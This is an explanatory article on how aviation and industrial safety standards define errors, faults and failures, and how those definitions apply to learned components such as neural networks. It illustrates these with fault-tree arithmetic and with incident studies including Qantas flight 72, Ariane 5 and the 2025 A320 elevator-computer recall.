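# Analysing emergent failures of learned components under safety standards

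## What do safety standards mean by error, fault and failure?

In failure analysis, safety engineers work out how a system can fail, what each failure would do to people and how often it is likely to happen. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial plant do this during design, and aviation regulators want to see the results before they approve an aeroplane. Engineers developed these methods for machinery and hand-written software. When such software fails, investigators expect to find a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code.

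A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from a statistical model fitted to data. One example is a neural network that estimates an aeroplane's position on the runway from a camera image. Such a network can give a badly wrong answer even when nobody can find a mistake in its code. The training data, the training procedure and the image may each be acceptable but together produce the wrong answer. This is an emergent failure, which arises from the interaction of factors, none of which is a defect sufficient to cause it alone. Whether established methods can deal with such failures depends first on what the standards mean by error, fault and failure.

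### The standards and their scope

In aviation, section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes sets a legal limit on how often dangerous system failures may occur, and the European rule is nearly the same. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, describes one acceptable but optional way to comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which refers manufacturers to a set of industry documents for the details.

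SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) applies to the aircraft as a whole and to its systems. It covers validation, which is checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification, which is checking that the design meets them. Its counterpart from the European standards body EUROCAE, *ED-79B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), explains that such discipline is needed because modern aircraft consist of many interdependent systems, and separate organisations often develop the parts.

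SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems* (2023), a 692-page companion volume, describes the methods for assessing safety. It applies to new and changed designs, but does not cover aircraft already in service or deliberate attacks.

DO-178C covers only airborne software. The American standards body RTCA finished it in 2011, the latest in a series that began in 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It quotes DO-178C's stated purpose, which is to give guidance for producing software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" that satisfies the airworthiness rules. DO-178C sets objectives for developers and mostly lets them choose the techniques.

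Outside aviation, IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a "horizontal" standard because it applies to a technology across industries, whereas a "vertical" standard applies to a single domain. ISO 26262 is the vertical standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software. It covers both systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in the design, and random hardware failures. During its revision between 2016 and 2018, engineers saw that a car could become dangerous even when nothing in it had failed, because a function had reached its limits. They wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for that case.

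### From error to failure condition

The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) defines an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that could produce a failure. Software engineers use "fault" to mean the manifestation of an error in the component, which may or may not cause a failure. The FAA's two circulars do not formally define "fault".

The two circulars define "failure" differently. The 2024 circular defines it as any occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or works wrongly. The 2022 circular uses the wording of DO-178C, which defines it as the inability to perform a function within specified limits. The definitions usually agree, but they differ when the specification is wrong, because software can then stay within its specified limits and still do something nobody intended. This is not rare. Rushby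 (2011) observes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that most software errors come from incorrect requirements.

A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. Many failures can lead to the same failure condition.

A design study shows how the four terms relate. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system, worked out for the FAA, that keeps an aeroplane on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a perception unit. Each unit estimates how far the aeroplane is to the left or right of the line and the angle at which it points, and the flight management system steers accordingly. Suppose a programmer on such a project gets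 a sign wrong, so that left becomes right. The programmer's mistake is the error. The distance with the wrong sign, once the software computes it, is the fault. The failure is the wrong correction that the software sends to the autopilot, and the failure condition is incorrect steering during landing.

Other engineers would label the same events differently. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the French aviation, rail and car industries, uses the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's definitions, in which a fault causes an error. The wrong sign in the code is then the fault, the wrong number in memory is the error, and the wrong output is still the failure. ISO 26262 uses the same order, so "a fault led to an error" makes sense to car engineers, but aircraft engineers would think it reverses cause and effect.

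### Severity, probability and assurance level

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their worst effects and allows each class a maximum probability. This probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur in the whole life of the fleet and divide that number by the fleet's total flight hours. The last column of the table gives the assurance level, which is how rigorously software must be developed if its failure could lead to a condition of that class.

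| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
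| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, once in a billion flight hours, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately and not to the aeroplane as a whole. It goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard against that total proved impractical. The authority assumed instead that an aeroplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

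10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby derives the same number in a second way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If no catastrophe is expected in that time, and each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic conditions each, the allowed probability of each condition is again about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Both derivations assume the figure of 100 conditions. Recent aircraft types also have fleets in the thousands, which fly far more than 10⁷ hours. The FAA has kept the number because the aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

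Approval requires more than meeting the probability target. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure. The FAA also applies the probability figures only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Engineers can find development errors in a simple device by testing every state. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states or run that many tests. Manufacturers therefore rely on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The more severe the worst failure condition, the more of this work they must do, although a suitable architecture, such as one with a backup, can change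 how much a given part needs.

In DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, Rushby counted 66 objectives at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. Level E has none. The objectives cover matters such as reviews and records that trace each requirement to code and tests, and some require checks by people independent of the developers. At level A, tests derived from the requirements must also meet a demanding criterion for exercising the branches in the code. The classes carry tolerable rates of failure, but the levels call for evidence that the software is correct, and Rushby points out that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

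### Hazard assessment, FMEA and fault trees

A functional hazard assessment comes early, before there is a detailed design. Analysts list what the aeroplane and its systems are supposed to do, ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, and assign each resulting failure condition to a severity class. Paul and colleagues did this for their runway system. At the level of the whole system they found two failure conditions, loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering. At the level of the perception units they found two more: no correction data from any of the three units, and misleading data from the three combined. All four arise during landing and all four are catastrophic, so the assessment calls for level A. (The researchers had chosen a level A case on purpose, to put their method of assurance under strain.)

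Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the distinct ways in which one element can fail, called its failure modes, and traces the effect of each on the system and the aeroplane. One of the runway cameras might deliver no image, which removes one of the three estimates and is easy to notice. It might also freeze, and its unit would then keep reporting a plausible but outdated position. An FMEA of every piece-part is not feasible for modern microelectronics, so analysts often work with functions instead and compensate for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, for instance that every failure mode leads to the failure condition they are worried about. The FAA warns that an FMEA usually captures only the dominant failure modes. It can miss an obscure one, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it.

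Fault tree analysis runs the other way. It begins with one failure condition at the top and works down through everything that could bring it about, joining the causes with logical gates. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur together; under an OR gate any one of them suffices. The smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to produce the top event are the minimal cut sets. Take the loss of data from all three perception units, and suppose for illustration that each unit fails with probability 10⁻³ on a one-hour flight, independently of the others. The AND gate gives

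10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹,

which just meets the target. Now add a power supply that all three units share and that fails with probability 10⁻⁶. It enters through an OR gate as a cut set of its own, and the total rises to about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. The design would also break the rule against single failures. Everything in the multiplication depends on independence, and for this reason the FAA counts any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as one single failure. A separate common mode analysis looks for shared causes, among them shared errors in specification and design.

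### How engineers train and test a learned component

The network inside each perception unit is a small example of offline supervised learning. "Offline" means that training ends before the system enters service. "Supervised" means that every training example comes with its right answer. In the notation of Delseny and colleagues, the training data are pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of an input and the correct output. Engineers choose a family of functions h_θ, where θ stands for a list of adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are chiefly its weights. They also choose a loss function L that measures how far an output lies from the correct one. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average loss over the n examples small:

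minimise (1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ) over θ.

The search may end without finding the best possible values. The engineers then fix the weights, and after that the component only applies the function it has learned.

Paul and colleagues used a public data set and a ready-made network. The images come from a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B, with a camera on its right wing, moves along one runway of Grant County International Airport. The network's makers shrank each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. These 128 numbers pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 artificial neurons to two outputs, the distance from the centre line and the heading angle. The network has only about 2,300 adjustable parameters. Its makers trained it on 179,327 images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies.

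The network was tested on a further 26,396 images, which were held out of training because a model may do well on examples it was fitted to and badly on others. The error measure was the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values, summed over the two outputs. The error was 3.2 for morning images, 3.7 for afternoon, 2.7 for overcast and 15.7 for night, so the night error was four to six times the daytime errors. A network trained only on afternoon images scored 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. These averages do not show how large the worst mistakes were or how likely an estimate is to be bad enough to steer the aeroplane off the runway.

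In machine learning, "error" means the measured difference between a model's output and the truth. A network can have a test error in this sense without any error in the aviation sense, since no model fits its data perfectly.

Test results also hold only for conditions like those in the test. The operating domain of a learned component is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and the data should represent that range. For this network, the data cover one simulated runway, one type of aeroplane and four kinds of light. Data cannot include every possible input even within the domain, so, as the National Academies point out, they are always an incomplete specification of what the component should do. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, which means that the right response to an input between known examples lies between the right responses to those examples. This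 assumption can fail for an ordinary image well inside the domain. Paul and colleagues class the resulting wrong output as a failure condition of the component, even where the network's behaviour is otherwise acceptable, and rely on downstream equipment to catch it.

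## How do the standards treat hidden errors and chains of events?

A mistake in software does no harm until the program runs the affected code in circumstances where the mistake matters. It can remain in a fleet of aircraft for years before that happens. DO-178C therefore describes a software failure as one step in a chain of events. Developers try to avoid the mistake, and system designers try to stop the chain before it affects the aeroplane.

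### From software error to failure condition

Section 2.3.1 of DO-178C describes a chain of five steps: error, fault, software failure, system response and effect on the aircraft. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, gives the section's title as "Relationship between Software Errors and Failure Conditions". The fault appears only when the program runs the affected part with data that trigger the error, and the software fails only if the fault reaches the output. The rest of the system may then use the bad output, reject it or switch to a backup, and this response determines what happens to the aircraft.

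The reversed sign in the runway system could sit in a routine that runs only after one of the three cameras has failed. While all the cameras work, the error is latent, and the system passes its tests and flies normally. If a camera then fails during a landing, the routine runs for the first time and a perception unit reports left as right. If other equipment compares this estimate with a correct one and discards it, the chain stops there and the aeroplane stays on the centre line. But if both remaining units run the same routine, their wrong estimates match and the aeroplane steers off.

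The camera failure in this example is a trigger. It did not introduce the software error, and the designers may have planned for such a failure. Many triggers are untested inputs or conditions rather than failures.

An error can also be an omission, since a missing requirement counts as an error in the aviation sense. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, collected 47 incidents since 1962, most of them in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. She traced 62% to the program's logic, 13% to stored data and 25% to sensor readings or commands. In 30% of the cases code was missing, often because no requirement covered the situation, and she judged that in 20% nobody could reasonably have known of the problem beforehand. She remarks that in all 47 cases the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to do. The percentages reflect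 one analyst's judgements, made in hindsight about incidents that people noticed, so they are not failure statistics.

Omissions are hard to find by testing against requirements. According to a note in DO-178C, which the FAA's guide reproduces, testers cannot fully check a program's response to abnormal inputs if the requirements do not specify the correct response. The standard also calls for developers to tell the people who assess the safety of the whole system about any requirements added during design. Holloway and Graydon observed that the argument behind DO-178C depends on that separate safety assessment and on the system requirements. If the safety assessors overlook a combination of events, software developers can meet every objective in the standard and still deliver a program that handles that combination badly.

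### Partitioning, dissimilar software and monitoring

DO-178C describes three architectural ways to break the chain of events. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a study from the British defence laboratory Dstl, reviews them and the evidence that they work.

Partitioning keeps a failure in one software component from spreading to others. The components may run on separate hardware, or they may share a processor if none can affect another's code, inputs, outputs or stored data. This protects a flight control program from another component that would overwrite its memory or take too much computing time, but it does not prevent the flight control program itself from producing a wrong result.

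Designers can guard against wrong results by adding a second source for the same function, but a second copy of the same program gives little protection. Two identical pumps usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will fail at the same moment because both contain the same error. In a fault tree, an AND gate over two independent units, each with failure probability p, gives a combined failure probability of p². For identical software with identical inputs, the combined probability is p. Separate sensors for each copy help only a little, since working sensors measure the same world and report nearly the same values.

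Such failures can occur even in software with a long service record. On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The crew had no ground spoilers, thrust reversers or automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. By then the software had run for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other event of this kind.

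The standard addresses common errors through dissimilar software, in which separate teams write programs for the same function in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program from one set of requirements. All the programs passed an acceptance test, but a much larger set of tests then revealed more shared faults than independent mistakes would have produced. A later study of over 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website found that the benefit of a second version shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. Students and hobbyists wrote these programs, so the results may not carry over to aircraft software. But during the project that led to the 777, Boeing's separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they no longer worked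 independently. Most of the dissimilarity in the 777's flight computers comes from three different processors and their compilers.

An error in requirements that all the teams share affects every team's work. DO-178C also states that the degree of dissimilarity is usually impossible to measure, and so treats dissimilarity as protection on top of the ordinary development work.

The third method is safety monitoring, in which separate equipment or software checks a function for signs of failure. The Airbus A320 combines it with dissimilarity. Its flight control system has two types of computer, the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and the spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), built around different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, so the two types use four different programs in all. If the outputs of the two channels differ by more than a set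 amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. By the end of 1992, the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. In one incident during that time, an air conditioning failure disabled both ELACs, which contained parts that did not meet the full temperature requirement. The SECs took over as intended.

A monitor catches only the errors its designers built it to recognise. The simplest kind, a watchdog timer, restarts a computer that has stopped sending signals. But in 87% of Prokop's incidents the software kept running and did the wrong thing, and she found that rebooting did not fix this. More elaborate schemes check each result and run an alternative routine if it fails the check. In one experiment on a naval command system of about 8,000 lines of code, this approach dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%.

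Engineers have no accepted way to turn such figures into a probability for the next system. IEC 61508 states that no algorithm can give the right combination of techniques for every application, and Ashmore and colleagues offer only a qualitative table. Engineers can therefore include a monitor or a second program in a fault tree, but they have no measured probability to assign to it when the failure under study is a software error.

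### Latent hardware failures and their arithmetic

Hardware engineers also use the word "latent", for a part that has broken without anyone noticing. A backup valve, for example, may be stuck for months without being noticed because nobody needs it. With a latent software error, nothing has broken and the program is the same as when it left the factory, a difference that matters in calculations.

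Suppose that a backup part fails at a rate λ₁ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that the failure is invisible in normal use, and that mechanics check the part every 1,000 hours and repair it if necessary. Just after a check the part is known to work. After t hours the probability that it has failed is approximately λ₁t, which climbs from zero to 0.01 just before the next check. The average over the interval T is

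λ₁T/2 = 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 / 2 = 0.005.

Now suppose that a dangerous condition arises if the main part fails while the backup is already dead. The main part also fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, independently, and the crew notices at once. The rate of the dangerous condition is then

0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This is low enough for a hazardous condition but 50 times too high for a catastrophic one. The designer can buy a better part or add another backup, or the airline can check more often. Checking every 20 hours lowers the result to 10⁻⁹. If nobody checked the backup during a life of 100,000 hours, it would be dead about 37% of the time on average.

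The calculation changes if the second failure is also hidden, because the aircraft then keeps flying with both parts failed. *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities*, on MathPages, criticises a worked example in ARP4761, the earlier edition of SAE International's handbook, on this point. The handbook's method gives the average rate at which a system enters the doubly failed state, but the article argues that the risk depends on how many flights take place in that state. For two parts with failure rates of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, checks every 500 and 2,500 hours and flights of five hours, the rate of entry is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, while the average probability per flight hour is above 10⁻⁸, more than forty times higher.

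These formulas don't work for design errors. Every copy of the software contains the error on delivery, so there is no moment at which it begins and therefore no λ₁. There is no useful T either, because a mechanic who inspects the computer will find that it matches its design, and a replacement will have the same error. How often the trigger occurs does vary, but Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate from that.

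A design error can also make a fault tree's conclusion wrong even when its hardware failure rates are correct. For example, the tree may show two sensor failures as harmless because the software ignores failed sensors. That conclusion is wrong if the software sometimes stops ignoring them.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124 (2005)

This happened on 1 August 2005 to a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur. As the aircraft climbed through about 38,000 feet, the speed display showed it as near both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The stall warning went off. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

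The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which supplies speed, attitude and acceleration to the flight controls. The unit contained six accelerometers, and its software was supposed to leave out any that failed. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the following order of events:

1. On 13 June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers fail to a reading of zero, but this one went on producing high values. The software excluded it.
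2. Over the next four years, the unit reset itself each time someone shut down and restarted the aircraft's electrical system.
3. On 1 August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed, about one second before the crew noticed the upset.
4. The software began to use accelerometer 5 again and sent false accelerations to the flight controls.

The latent error was the flaw that let the software readmit a sensor it had already rejected. Johnson and Holloway report in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that the flaw dated from the unit's original software and that testing had not revealed it.

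The designers had planned for accelerometer failures, so the first one had little effect. The maintenance computer recorded an internal fault, but the rules allowed the aeroplane to keep flying with the same unit, and the hidden hardware failure lasted more than four years. The manufacturer had records of four other units with two failed accelerometers, none of which had produced false output. Nobody had analysed the combination of a sensor that failed high, a reset and a second failure. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* attributes this gap to testing that covered only the unit's original specification.

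A barrier in the primary flight computer reduced the first pitching motion by comparing the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a second, independent unit. According to Defense Daily, the manufacturer had kept this function because leaving it in was easier than taking it out.

### Qantas flight 72 (2008)

Three years later, on 7 October 2008, another ADIRU sent out bad data in a different way on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three ADIRUs began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, for all flight parameters. The autopilot disconnected at 12:40:28, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. At 12:42:27 the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, by pushing the nose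 down. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, the aircraft lost 650 feet, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

The latent error was in the algorithm those computers used to process the angle of attack. The algorithm normally filtered out false readings very effectively. After rejecting one spike, it kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike from the same unit was present when that time ran out, the false value went through. The ATSB (2011) called this a limitation that could matter only "in a very specific situation". This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to the final report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*.

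Airbus had clearly foreseen bad data from one unit, since the algorithm existed to reject it, but the design did not cover spikes with this timing. A fault tree would not readily have exposed the gap, because "one ADIRU gives wrong data" was an expected event with a working defence, and the danger depended on the pattern of the wrong data over about a second. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from a single ADIRU could not corrupt its output.

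Investigators never explained the other half of the chain, why the ADIRU had started to produce spikes. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, they concluded that a rare internal or external event had probably triggered them. A second Qantas flight had an ADIRU malfunction in the same area that December, which encouraged speculation about a nearby naval radio station. QF72 therefore has a definite cause in the sense that DO-178C needs, an error that a design change removed, even though its trigger remains unexplained.

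### Ariane 5 (1996)

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a clear example of a backup failing because it ran the same software as the primary system. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that on 4 June 1996 the rocket left its course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

Two inertial reference units, one a backup for the other, tracked which way the rocket was pointing. They had identical hardware and software. The software came from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and included a function that aligned the units before launch. Its results were useless after lift-off, but an Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. The function calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Programmers had protected comparable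 conversions nearby against overflow, but not this one.

Ariane 5 produced a value much higher than the software's designers had expected and too large for the number format they had used. The backup unit detected the overflow and, as designed, shut down. The active unit did the same within about one data cycle, leaving the rocket without guidance 37 seconds after main engine ignition began. Its nozzles swung to their extreme positions and it veered sharply. The forces broke the links between the boosters and the core stage, which triggered the self-destruct system, as the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) explains.

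Shutting a unit down makes sense when its hardware has failed at random, because the backup probably still works. But no part of either unit had broken before the overflow. The cause was a design error, and shutting down was the wrong response because both units had the same software and flew the same trajectory.

The developers had not foreseen any of this, although the necessary information existed. According to BTW Media, the specification for the inertial units omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, and system tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units. The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors. It added that adequate analysis and tests of the units or the complete control system could have detected the problem, according to the text reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*. The missed error on Ariane differs from the one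 on flight 72 because an engineer who fed the planned trajectory to a real unit on the ground would have seen it shut down.

### The Airbus A320 elevator computer recall (2025)

The most recent case is still open. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive.

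The airline identified the second of the aircraft's two ELACs as the cause in its fault report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation authority (BEA), adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

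Airbus suspected the computer's latest software standard, L104. On 28 November it told airlines to go back to the previous standard, L103+, and European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required the change before an affected aircraft's next flight, except for short positioning flights without passengers. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

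The suspected trigger is cosmic radiation. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that Airbus found L104 susceptible to such events. A bit flip is a random hardware event, so its rate can in principle be estimated. Whether it moves the elevators depends on the design, so under this explanation, the latent error is whatever made L104 less able than L103+ to tolerate a corrupted value.

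Engineers have long known about bit flips, and both regulators have published guidance on them. The main defence is redundancy, in which healthy channels outvote a corrupted one. Software can add another defence. On the A380's landing gear system, Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked in a team that kept three copies of every critical value and restored a damaged copy from the others. A note in DO-178C mentions techniques of this sort for systems whose requirements assign this protection to software.

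The general hazard was therefore familiar, but it is unclear why L104 did not withstand it. Daniels suspects that the new version introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies. He calls this a guess, because Airbus had released no further information. It is also unclear from outside who was responsible for the function. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* Without the safety assessment for L104, outsiders cannot tell whether its analysts missed the combination or considered it and wrongly judged the defences adequate.

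EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July 2026, keeps the ban on L104 and permits L103+ and later software standards. EASA warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the airframe's strength. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Regulators thus ordered a fleet-wide design change because of a suspected error, before investigators had established the chain of events from that error to the upset.

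## Why do the standards assume that software failures have a determinate cause?

The A320 recall made sense to safety engineers because they generally assume that a software failure comes from some feature of the design and that a version without this feature will not fail in the same way. This assumption appears in IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure.

### Three claims in one definition

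IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, uses nearly the same wording. There is no third kind, as Ladkin (2018) points out in *Systematic and random error in systems*, so every software failure counts as systematic.

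The definition combines three claims that are not equally well supported: the same input and internal state will reproduce the failure, the failure has a specific cause, and a design change will remove it.

Repetition is the safest of these assumptions. A note to the definition of systematic failure adds that engineers can induce one by simulating its cause. For an ordinary program this works if they recreate everything the program depends on, which can be hard. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times, then gives a wrong output on the next run because the counter returns to zero, even if the input never changes. A tester who records only the inputs will think the failure is random. Stored data, the contents of a memory cache and other programs on the same processor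 can mislead a tester in the same way.

The claim that each failure has a specific cause depends on the records that link requirements to code and tests. At level A, the branch criterion tightens these links. As Rushby explains, tests derived from the requirements can meet this criterion only if the requirements are detailed enough to have much the same branches as the code, and the tests expose any code they cannot reach. After a failure, investigators can look for a line that does not meet its requirement, or for a requirement that is wrong.

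In aviation, the cause of a software failure is usually a requirement. Daniels and Tudor give two examples in which an A320 ran off the end of a runway. In Warsaw in 1993, the ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software had to wait until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In São Paulo in 2007, one reverser was out of service and the pilot pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, but a requirement allowed reverse thrust only if both levers were at idle or reverse. Both times, the software met its specification. These requirements were contributing factors, so an accident can have several causes even when the software's part in it has only one.

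The third claim, that a change of design removes the failure, goes further than the definition. Under the definition, only such a change can eliminate the failure, but it may not be enough. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from a safety consultancy, the standards committee assumed that a fix would always be completely effective, and saw no reason to count failures that would not happen again.

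Experience does not fully support this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. exida adds that some companies classify most field failures as systematic, which distorts their failure rates, since a safety device that failed to act was dangerous however the failure was classified.

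The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, has since weakened the definition in its general vocabulary, Electropedia. The 2015 entry for *systematic failure* defines it as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". A note still places the cause in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance, but the entry omits the word "deterministic" and the statement about elimination. IEC 61508 keeps the older text. Ladkin partly blames the difference on the committees, which have almost no members in common.

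Some of the three claims can be true of a learned component while others are false, since a network with fixed weights can repeat a failure exactly even if nobody can identify its cause.

### How random and systematic failures came to be treated differently

Hardware engineers had good reasons to treat failure statistically. Equipment contains many parts, which degrade in different ways and at different speeds. Nobody can predict when one unit will fail, but a large number of units will fail at a fairly steady rate. The engineers did not include design errors in that rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that certification had traditionally considered only physical failures, which was sometimes reasonable because designs were simple and changed gradually, so one could plausibly argue that they were almost certainly correct.

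Software does not wear out, so it has no physical failures to count. Its designers also cannot rely on a safety margin as mechanical engineers do. A beam that holds two tonnes in a test will hold one tonne in service, but a program that handles the inputs 1 and 3 correctly may still fail on 2.

According to DO-178A (1985) and a 1992 draft of DO-178B, the aviation committees examined techniques for estimating the probability of errors left after verification. They wanted to set numerical requirements but concluded that the available methods did not give results they could trust, so they set objectives for the development process instead. As Littlewood and Strigini read it, the guidance required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software met it, accepted an inadequate method of certification.

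The wording in IEC 61508 is the same as in entry 191-04-19 of an IEC vocabulary, as EEMUA's *Systematic Failures* shows. That vocabulary dates from 1990 (IEC, 2015). The committee behind IEC 61508 required calculated rates for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones. This omission was deliberate, according to *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020). A note in the standard explains that engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", which grades how suitable a component is for a safety function at a given level without giving a probability. ISO 26262 similarly relies on strict development processes for systematic failures and sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, as Rajaram (2020) explains for the chipmaker Texas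 Instruments.

Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, a paper limited to hardware, reports that groups of experts compiled the lists of required processes from their own experience and sometimes borrowed from other industries. The lists were not based on measurements of what works, and they differ between standards. For example, burn-in, which is running new hardware for a while to weed out early failures, appears in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 but not in the railway standards or in DO-254, the aviation guidance for electronic hardware. Littlewood and Strigini, in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system.

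### Why testing cannot show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour

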